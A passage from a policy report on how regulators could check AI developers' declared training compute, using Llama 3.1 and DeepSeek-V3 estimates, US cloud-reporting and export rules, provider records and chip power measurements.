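| Peak speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s | The chip maker |
| Utilisation | 38–43 per cent | Outsiders can only check that it is plausible |
| Energy | 700 watts per chip (rated) | The power company, if it metered the site |

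Meta trained the model on its own cluster, so there was no cloud company's bill to compare with the chip-hours. When a model is available only through an online service, outsiders can't confirm the first row either.

### What a gap of 2 or 10 proves

Honest estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, more than Meta's do. Erben and colleagues allow for a factor of 2, a limit they take from a 2022 Epoch AI study that found no larger gap even when the estimator had to guess some inputs. Sevilla and Heim worked on both studies.

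Small, honest mistakes can produce such gaps. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Meta had trained the 405-billion-parameter model in 39.3 million chip-hours on 16.55 trillion tokens. But the chip-hours are the total for all three Llama 3.1 models, and the token count is the amount Meta's preliminary experiments had suggested, not the amount it used. With these inputs, the hardware method gives 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the parameter method gives 4.0 × 10^25, which differ by a factor of 1.4. Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger error. An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so confusing the two changes the estimate by a factor of 2. When a chip uses several formats and the records don't distinguish them, Erben and colleagues would assume the smallest, which may overstate the compute but won't understate it.

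Near the threshold, a twofold gap between estimates can determine whether a run counts as over it. Suppose a developer's parameter estimate is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware estimate for the same run is 1.4 × 10^25. The developer may have left a phase of training out of the first figure, or the chip-hours used for the second may include abandoned experiments. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to leave out such experiments if they only taught the staff something. Both explanations fit the numbers, but only the first would mean that the developer had broken the rules.

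Whether the average of the two figures exceeds the threshold depends on the type of mean. Erben and colleagues recommend that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. An annex to their study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which is 9.8 × 10^24, just under it.

If a regulator acted only when the gap exceeded the study's factor of 10, a developer whose chips had done 9 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9.5 × 10^24 without prompting action. Erben and colleagues also count conflicts with a developer's other disclosures as evidence, so they don't propose ignoring every smaller gap, but they give no rule for gaps between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10.

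Part of the tolerance exists because outsiders have to guess. A regulator who can demand measured utilisation, the number format and a list of what the chip-hours include should expect estimates within about 20 per cent of Meta's. If a developer has supplied all of that and its figures still differ by a factor of 2, it should be able to explain exactly where the difference comes from.

### Demanding the inputs

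Matching figures cannot rule out fraud, so Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator ask for the inputs behind each estimate and compare them with information from other parties, such as cloud companies. They add that even this would not give complete assurance, which would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

A check of the run would start with logs of chip use for its whole length, because raw logs are harder to invent than totals. Logs of Meta's run would show a failure every three hours or so, a restart after each one, and a 1 to 2 per cent drop in speed in the middle of the day, when higher temperatures slowed the chips. A forger would have to make all of this consistent with the maintenance records and the weather. But logs on this scale are also hard to read. With 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues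 suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of chips, utilisation and running time. Averages are easier to handle, but they lose much of the detail that makes logs hard to fake. A regulator could ask everyone for averages and keep the right to demand the full logs for a few days of its choice.

Developers will resist disclosing a model's design and the size of its dataset, which they regard as trade secrets, more than utilisation, which they regard as somewhat less sensitive. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. Epoch AI prefers the parameter method for its public database whenever it has enough information, because outsiders who use the hardware method usually have to assume the utilisation. A regulator with the power to demand that number doesn't have to assume it.

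### What developers publish now

Meta's paper is close to what Erben and colleagues would want a developer to submit, although it lacks a timeline and full information about the data. Few developers have followed its example. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers' openness, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

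By December 2026, less was known about the training compute of the most advanced models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, went through a timeline of leading models and found none whose developer had reported its training compute. Almost all of those from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, according to Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts the database. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4.

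Existing estimates for other models are much less certain than those for Llama. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains Epoch AI's three confidence labels, each of which stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. A "confident" estimate, based for example on a developer's statement of how many chips it used and for how long, may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction. A "likely" estimate, which might rest on a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast, may be off by a factor of 10. A "speculative" estimate, often based on a comparison with models of similar ability, may be off by a factor of 31. For an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the range would therefore be 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 if it were confident, and 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 if it were speculative. Both ranges include 9 × 10^24, so neither estimate would show that a developer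 who declared that figure was lying.

A rough estimate of the very largest runs is enough for some purposes. Even if the figure for GPT-6 Astra were 31 times too high, the model would still exceed the EU threshold, though it would fall below the American ones.

*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) argues that companies should have to publish the compute used for each model. It points out that the companies already have the numbers and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for more openness in September 2026. Publication would let outsiders see which models a developer places above a threshold, and a company might hesitate to give the public and a regulator different figures. But to test a published figure, outsiders would also need either the number of active parameters and training tokens or the chip-hours and utilisation, which are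 the details developers are most reluctant to share.

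## DeepSeek-V3: a declared figure that outsiders disputed

Nobody had much reason to doubt Meta's figures for Llama. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published similarly detailed figures for DeepSeek-V3, a model of comparable ability, and many people did not believe them. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about 2.79 million chip-hours, for $5.576 million. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. It calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly.

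### What the figure covered

Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of the chip-hours. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and fine-tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get the cost, and stated that this excluded earlier research and trial runs.

The rental price was hypothetical. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. So, as with Llama, there was no cloud company's bill to compare with the chip-hours.

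DeepSeek also fine-tuned V3 partly on answers from an early version of R1, its reasoning model, and did not say whether the 5,000 hours include generating them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that computation would count if the answers stayed private.

### Why people doubted it

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that this level of ability was supposed to need clusters of about 16,000 chips. Suspicion spread in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3, and share prices fell. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* joked that the company should perhaps have called itself "DeepFake".

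Part of the disbelief came from a bad comparison. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* argues that investors compared the cost of one final training run with figures from American companies that probably included much more, such as staff and experiments. The heads of those companies also had an incentive to quote high costs because they were raising money to cover them.

The number of parameters each model uses per token helps explain the gap in chip-hours. V3 is divided into experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, 11 times as many, and Meta trained it on nearly the same number of tokens. The harder question was how V3 could perform so well with so few active parameters.

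### Two estimates of the run

The parameter method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later hardware paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the compute at about 250 billion operations per token, including attention. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a third of the EU threshold.

The hardware method is harder to apply to V3 because DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit numbers and the rest in higher precision, and the chip's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers. For each peak, the table shows the utilisation implied by the 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training.

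| Count of operations | Total (FLOP) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| DeepSeek's count per token | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% | 19% |

The 16-bit figures are close to the 38 to 43 per cent that Meta reported, and the 8-bit figures are just below the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI calculated 23 per cent of the 8-bit peak, but it assumed a slower type of H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe.

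Low utilisation is expected with this design because V3 sends each token to eight experts, most of them on other chips, and the chips have to wait for the data. Epoch AI calculated that one of the several transfers required could have taken 11 days over the cluster's network, and that all of them together could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by keeping much of the traffic between neighbouring chips and calculating while data was in transit. Epoch AI concluded that the run looked, if anything, expensive for a model of this kind, and that there was no evidence of under-reporting.

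An investigator who guessed the utilisation could have been badly wrong about the compute. One early estimate, in a discussion on the LessWrong page of the user artemium, assumed 40 per cent of 8-bit peak, which gives 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 70 per cent more than the simple formula gives. A regulator who applied the whole range of 20 to 60 per cent to the 8-bit peak would get 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the EU threshold, so it does not settle which side V3 was on, as it did for Llama.

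DeepSeek's later paper matches the declaration almost exactly. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours. But both documents come from DeepSeek, so the match, like the one between Meta's figures, shows only that the company's records are consistent with each other.

The declaration is plausible for this one run. Its weak point is the number of training tokens, which nobody outside DeepSeek can count. To pass 10^25 FLOP, V3 would have needed about 40 trillion tokens and 7.2 million chip-hours, which would have taken 147 days on the declared cluster. There is no published evidence of a run that size, but the published figures alone can't rule one out.

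### One run, all the experiments and all the chips

DeepSeek gave the $5.6 million figure only for the final training run. People who called it false often confused the compute for that run with the compute for all the experiments behind it and with the number of chips the company owned.

DeepSeek has not published the total compute used for its experiments. Patel and colleagues note that one of V3's main innovations, a way to store less data about earlier text, took a team several months and many chip-hours to develop. Failed runs can add to the total. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025 while working on V3's successor. A declaration that covered only the successful run would omit the compute used for experiments and failed runs, which the EU's rules on experiments would largely permit.

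The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's chips also comes from Patel and colleagues, who believed in January 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. About 10,000 were H800s, another 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were presumably H20s, a much slower version for China. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before the export restrictions. Patel and colleagues put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips, kept them in several places and used them for trading, serving customers and research.

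One firm made these estimates, and the public part of its analysis does not show how. Even if they are right, they do not contradict the declaration, because a company with 50,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they built could have connected up to 16,384 chips, and that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over two thousand, but they are describing one cluster, not all the chips the company had.

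The size of DeepSeek's chip stock matters for finding undeclared runs. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s during the 55 days of V3's pre-training, the run used about a tenth of their combined computing time. The remaining chips could have done several more runs of the same size, or one run above the EU threshold. The V3 declaration doesn't cover how those chips were used, so a regulator would have to ask.

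### Allegations about the newer models

A senior US State Department official has since told Reuters, according to Asia Times, that DeepSeek had large volumes of high-end Nvidia chips and had tried to obtain H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed claims from unnamed sources that smugglers had brought Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, into China for DeepSeek's next model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such an operation.

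Another senior official repeated the accusation in February 2026, in a Reuters story carried by Arab News. The official said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, which were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that it would remove technical signs of their use, but declined to explain how the government knew. DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to politicising trade and technology, but did not say where the chips had come from.

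DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and press reports disagreed about what the company had disclosed. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training. Gizchina reported that the company had not named its training chips. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei's chips had played some part, but that nobody outside the company knew how large.

The first published technical evidence came in November 2026 from Will DePue, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which depend on a starting value, the seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue recovered the traces from published models and searched for the seed and hardware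 that would reproduce them. The result matched the declared hardware for all 24 models whose developers had named it. V3 matched Hopper, which is consistent with the H800s DeepSeek declared, although the method cannot tell an H800 from an H100. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell.

The traces identify the type of chip that created the initial numbers, and DePue treats them as evidence, but not proof, that the same type did the training. They do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke export rules. Unemployment Labs also estimates that V3 would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the declared 2,048, but this estimate is based on the model's size and DeepSeek's own token count.

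The officials' claims concern how many chips DeepSeek had, which chips it used for V4 and how it got them. None of this is evidence that DeepSeek understated V3's compute. If the claims are true, though, they are a reason to trust the company's unverifiable statements less, including its token count.

### Working backwards from performance

The original doubts about V3 rested on an informal version of a real method. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. A common form is

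L = E + A ÷ C^α

where L is the error, C the compute, E the error that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α constants that researchers fit to earlier runs. An investigator who knows L can solve for C. The result is very sensitive, because α is small. If α were 0.1, an error of 1 per cent in L − E would change the estimate of C by about 10 per cent, and an error of 10 per cent would change it by a factor of about 2.6.

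Developers rarely publish L, and their figures are hard to compare because they measure it on different texts. Outsiders therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They plot the scores of models with known compute, draw a curve through them, and read off the compute that corresponds to a new model's score. They then have to correct for gains in efficiency. If these cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year, a model released t years after a reference model should match it with

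C = C(reference) ÷ g^t

Patel and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 for g, and one of 10 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Matching Llama should therefore have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 4, or about 1.5 × 10^25 if g is 10. Both predictions are above the EU threshold and at least four times the 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP that V3 probably used.

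The prediction is very different with GPT-4 as the reference model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With a g of 4, a developer could have matched it 21 months later with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of what DeepSeek declared. V3 was better than GPT-4, so one would expect it to have taken more. The two predictions differ by a factor of 11, so whether V3 looks suspicious depends on which reference model the investigator chooses.

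Average efficiency gains are a poor guide to the difference between two particular models. Llama 3 70B, a smaller model from Meta, took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored well below it, which Epoch AI attributes to V3's better design. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* lists improvements including a mixture-of-experts design, 8-bit arithmetic and training the model to predict several tokens at once. The 8-bit arithmetic reduces chip time but not the number of operations, so it helps explain V3's low cost but not its low FLOP count. It is uncertain how much compute the mixture-of-experts design saves. A paper cited in the discussion on artemium's page put the gain at up to 20 times, but extrapolated that figure from runs thousands of times smaller than V3's.

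Training on another model's outputs distorts the estimate further, because the new model gains abilities that took someone else's compute to develop. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models, and the American official quoted in February 2026 said DeepSeek had probably trained V4 on the outputs of several American models. A developer can also tune a model to the benchmarks or publish only the favorable results.

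Training compute is harder to infer from the test scores of reasoning models, because they score higher when they spend more compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason why the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. The choice of test also matters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own report, found that the smaller V4 model at its highest reasoning setting beat the previous best open model at mathematics and coding, but was far behind the larger V4 model on factual knowledge, which depends more on a model's size. An investigator using only the mathematics scores could easily overestimate the smaller model's training compute.

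All of these distortions make a model's training compute look larger than it was. A high score with a low declared figure therefore has several innocent explanations, and a regulator could not fine anyone on that basis. A low score doesn't prove innocence either, because a developer can waste compute or hold back its best model.

The method is still useful for choosing which developers to question. It needs no cooperation from the developer, and it would have flagged V3 because the model performed like those above the EU threshold while its declared compute was well below it. A regulator could then have asked for the numbers of active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours, and the reasons for the unusual efficiency. DeepSeek had already published most of this, and other developers can test its explanation for the efficiency by training small models with and without the same techniques.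 A company that claimed similar efficiency but would not explain it would be a better target for an investigation than DeepSeek.

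## American reporting rules: using cloud providers' records

Meta and DeepSeek trained on their own machines, but other developers rent chips from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. The provider records how many chips each customer used and for how long, because it charges for them. American governments have tried to use this information in two ways. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for rules requiring providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, but the rules never took effect. An export rule of November 2026 requires data-centre operators to find out whether their large customers are owned by companies from China or other embargoed countries.

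### The duties under Executive Order 14110

The order gave separate duties to developers, owners of clusters and cloud companies.

| Who had to report | Trigger | Content of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to (10^23 if the data is mainly biological sequences) | The training, the protection of the model's parameters, and safety test results |
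| Owners of large clusters | A cluster in one data centre, with a fast internal network and a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s | Its existence, location and total computing power |
| American cloud companies | A foreign customer training a model above 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size | The customer's identity and the training run |

The first two duties rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. In January 2024, the White House said it had used the act to make developers report. The third duty needed new regulations.

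The duty to report large clusters was the most promising for finding undeclared runs, because it did not depend on a developer admitting that a model existed. An official with a list of these clusters could have asked each owner what the chips had been doing. But the limit was a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, which takes about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if one counts their speed with 8-bit numbers. The invented developer Northmoor has only 20,000 H100s, yet at a realistic speed they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. A cloud company that rented those chips to a foreign developer would not have had to report the run either, because its duty applied only if both the model and the cluster were over their limits.

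The Commerce Department proposed two sets of rules to put the order into practice. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, including those who bought through resellers, and report those customers' large training runs. In September 2024 it proposed that developers and cluster owners report every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months. Neither proposal was final when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The identity checks had a separate basis in an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place.

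Even if both proposals had become law, cloud companies would have reported only on foreign customers. An American developer renting from an American provider would have reported its own training runs to the government, and the provider would not have had to verify the report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed extending the providers' records to domestic customers who use enough compute to train the most advanced models. It also argued that neither the order nor the EU's AI Act had a practical way to gather evidence or make spot checks.

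### The banking model

The idea of making providers identify their customers comes from banking. Banks have to establish who a customer is and who really owns a company that opens an account, keep records, and report suspicious transactions. The authorities can then look for money laundering without watching every account themselves. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. (Both are also among the authors of *Governing Through the Cloud*.)

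Their scheme would start with a compute threshold that government and industry set together and revise as technology changes. Nearly all customers would fall below it and notice nothing. For customers above it, providers would verify their identity, keep records of their use, and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw two advantages over controlling the sale of chips. A provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time, which a seller can't do once it has shipped a chip. The scheme would also cover foreign companies that are barred from buying advanced chips but could still rent them.

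Heim and colleagues later described four roles for cloud providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and refusing service to those who break the rules. They cite precedents such as airlines, which have to check passengers' identities and sometimes deny them boarding.

The comparison with banks works less well for measuring computing than for identifying customers. If a law requires banks to report transfers above a certain sum, a bank can tell from its records which transfers to report. But a cloud provider's bill shows how much computing a customer could have done, which may be several times the amount that went into any one model.

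### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, foreign companies could rent chips that American law stopped them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein.

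The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exception when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Operators that already have the chips also need a licence if they later start serving such a customer. Those that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

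"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's declared cluster of 2,048 H800s would have about 32 million units. At the realistic speed used for Northmoor, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The limit is therefore low enough to cover customers whom Executive Order 14110 would not have covered.

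To comply, an operator has to find out several things about a customer:

- where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters;
- whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls it, directly or indirectly;
- whether it is using the chips for somebody else;
- how much computing power it receives, counting sites that work together over a network as one;
- whether it uses the chips for a commercial recommender system, such as an online shop's product suggestions, which the rule exempts.

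A customer's name and address are not enough to answer all of these questions. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If the report is right, a check that identified only Speedmatrix would have missed Alibaba. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so the final user could be one of its customers. American export law counts wilful blindness as knowledge, which gives operators a reason to keep asking who the final user is.

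The exemption for recommender systems is harder to apply because the operator has to know what the chips are doing as well as who is using them. The operator can take the customer's word or look for evidence in its own measurements.

The rule helps only indirectly with checking training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not list reports of training runs or their total FLOP in its summary of the rule's requirements. A French or Texan developer with no owners in the listed countries can rent any number of chips without the rule requiring a licence for the service. The Bureau addressed training more directly in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, where it told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping companies from most foreign countries train models covered by the export controls. The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally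 rescinds it.

Other parts of American export policy also produce customer records. The Bureau's rule on chip exports, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, asked licence applicants to list remote users connected to China, Russia and six other places, and required the buyer to screen for unauthorised users. The November rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. An official investigating an undeclared run could start from such records if the government lets export-control enforcers share them.

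### What a provider can see

Cloud providers collect most of their data for ordinary business reasons. Seferis and Fist (2026) summarise the available data in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, drawing on Heim and colleagues.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Use in checking a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, payments and login details | Yes | Connects the chips to a company |
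| Type and number of chips, and rental period | Yes, to reserve and bill for them | Limits how much compute the customer could have used |
| Network speed between servers, internet traffic and energy use | Yes, to monitor the equipment | Shows whether the chips could work as one cluster and whether they were busy |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | Some providers do | Narrows the estimate of compute and the type of work |
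| Code, training data and settings | No | Would show what the customer trained |

Ten thousand chips on a fast internal network could train one large model, but the same number scattered among ordinary servers would be much less suitable. Internet traffic is a clue to whether chips are serving a model to the public, since such a model receives requests and sends answers all day.

Heim and colleagues think providers could likely use data like these to estimate roughly how much compute a job used and to tell whether it was training or inference, without reading the customer's code. They say providers would still have to develop the techniques. Telling training from inference depends largely on measurements taken on the chips, and researchers tested such measurements in 2026. A provider currently needs access to a customer's code and data to establish what data the customer trained on or whether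 it ran a particular safety test.

### A rental of 10,000 chips

Suppose that Northmoor had rented chips for its model A instead of using its own. The provider's bill shows 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. The most they could have done is

10,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about what A really took. Northmoor has declared 8 × 10^24.

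The cloud bill is consistent with that declaration. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy all 10,000 chips for about 23 days. Northmoor could say that it spent the other 37 days on experiments, failed runs and inference, or that it reserved more time than it needed. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the compute used, and an under-reported figure will always be below that limit.

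The bill does let the regulator ask a much better question, which is how Northmoor used all the chip time it rented. If one training run had used the whole rental, it would have taken between 1.0 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the usual utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent. That whole range is above the EU threshold. Northmoor's figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP can be true only if the run used part of the rental or was unusually inefficient, because a run of that size spread over all 60 days would mean a utilisation of 16 per cent. Northmoor therefore has to account for 8.8 million chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, they would have cost Northmoor nearly $18 million, and a company that spends that much on experiments should have notes and results from them.

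The provider may be able to test Northmoor's answer. If Northmoor says the chips were idle for five weeks, the energy records should show it. If it says they were answering customers' questions, there should be matching internet traffic. The claim that they were running experiments is the hardest to disprove, because a series of smaller training jobs uses the same chips and network as a large one.

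A cloud provider's bill also makes it harder to falsify the figures in a concordance check. If Northmoor told the regulator that it had used 5.6 million chip-hours in total, the provider's figure of 14.4 million would show that this was false. Northmoor would have to admit to the full rental and then give an innocent explanation for most of it.

The upper limit works best for clearing small customers. Someone who rented 900 H100s for 60 days could have done at most 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP on them, with every chip at its full 8-bit speed, so that rental could not have passed 10^25. The regulator should use the 8-bit speed because a 16-bit limit would be too low for a developer that trained as DeepSeek did. For Northmoor's rental, the 8-bit limit is 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also just above the American thresholds. The limit covers only the chips on that bill, and a customer may have others elsewhere.

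### When the provider is not an outsider

Many of the largest developers own data centres, so a rule about rentals could miss them. Heim and colleagues would count a company that supplies its own AI researchers as a compute provider, so that it could not avoid the rule by calling the use internal. This closes the legal gap but weakens the evidence, because the records of Northmoor's data-centre division would still be Northmoor's own account. Executive Order 14110's requirement to report large clusters had an advantage here because it applied to owners as well as renters, and outsiders have some chance of noticing a large cluster that its owner has not reported.

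Other developers rent from companies that have a stake in their success. Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A provider that profits from a model has little reason to volunteer evidence against its developer. But it may have more reason to keep accurate records, because its accounts, tax returns and capacity plans depend on them. To falsify the chip-hours, the two companies would have to collude and the provider would have to alter its books to match. A legal duty with penalties for the provider would make this not worth the risk for a company with many other customers to lose.

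### Confidentiality

Customers expect cloud companies not to inspect their work, and some customers compete with their provider. Heim and colleagues reply that the checks they propose mostly use data that providers already have and do not require access to code, training data or the model itself. This addresses concerns about stolen models better than concerns about business plans, because a large reservation can reveal that a developer is about to train a new model, and rivals would value knowing when. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers identify customers by code numbers when they exchange reports. But so few companies can afford the largest runs that the size of an order might still identify the customer.

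A threshold limits how many customers the reporting rules affect. Providers could still lose business, since a foreign government might prefer a cloud company that does not report to the US government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad.

### Data centres in other countries

Developers could also move their training to places with fewer rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. The November 2026 rule instead attaches conditions to the chips. An operator in Johor may never have done business in the United States, but it needs American chips and risks losing its supply if it serves certain customers without a licence. The Bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls. According to Tan, the Malaysian government was already preparing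 to warn its data-centre operators a few days after the rule took effect, because the United States had targeted companies there.

Unlike the United States, the European Commission does not control the supply of American chips, so it would depend on foreign governments to obtain a provider's records from abroad. Control over American chips gives Washington no leverage over a data centre that runs entirely on Chinese chips.

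### Work divided among providers

A developer could split a training run among several accounts or providers so that no provider sees a run large enough to report. Seferis and Fist studied whether authorities could detect this and concluded that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They count detection as successful if a developer would need three years or more to finish the run undetected, by which time the model would be out of date. They do not claim that detection would make hidden runs impossible.

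Their conclusion comes from an analysis of possible scenarios. It depends on the assumptions that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that all of them verify their customers, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Fist also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, on which the study builds, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

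The assumption about the number of providers is reasonable for the very largest models but doubtful at the EU threshold, because probably far more than ten companies have enough chips to rent out for a run of that size. Seferis and Fist say the exact number is not important, but every additional provider would also have to take part. Shared reporting is the larger obstacle. Seferis and Fist say it is technically easy, because providers already collect the data, but that it is only partly in place. The United States, the EU and China would have to agree on who receives the reports, but the November rule was written to keep Chinese companies away from the same chips.

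## Three experiments of 2026: recognising training from chip measurements

Seferis and Fist's method for catching divided training runs works only if each provider can recognise training on its own chips. The same problem arises with Northmoor, which could claim that its chips spent most of the quarter answering customers' questions. Billing records can't show whether a chip was training, because a customer pays the same for it whatever it does. Researchers have therefore tried to use physical measurements to tell whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. This is called workload classification. Three experiments from 2026 tested it on real chips. One used the chip's own readings, and the other two used a probe clamped around the chip's power cables.

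### Why training and inference look different

During training, a chip repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update is the most distinctive part of training. The chip's current dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip is mainly moving numbers to and from memory.

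*The Cost of Context* (2026) describes two phases of inference. The chip first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units fully busy and draws a lot of power for a short time. It then generates the answer one token at a time and draws less power, because it spends most of this phase loading the model's parameters from memory. Requests also arrive at irregular times, so the pattern rarely repeats exactly. Unlike inference, training requires the chip to store error calculations and the optimiser's records as well as the parameters, and the chip usually fills this space early in the run and keeps it full.

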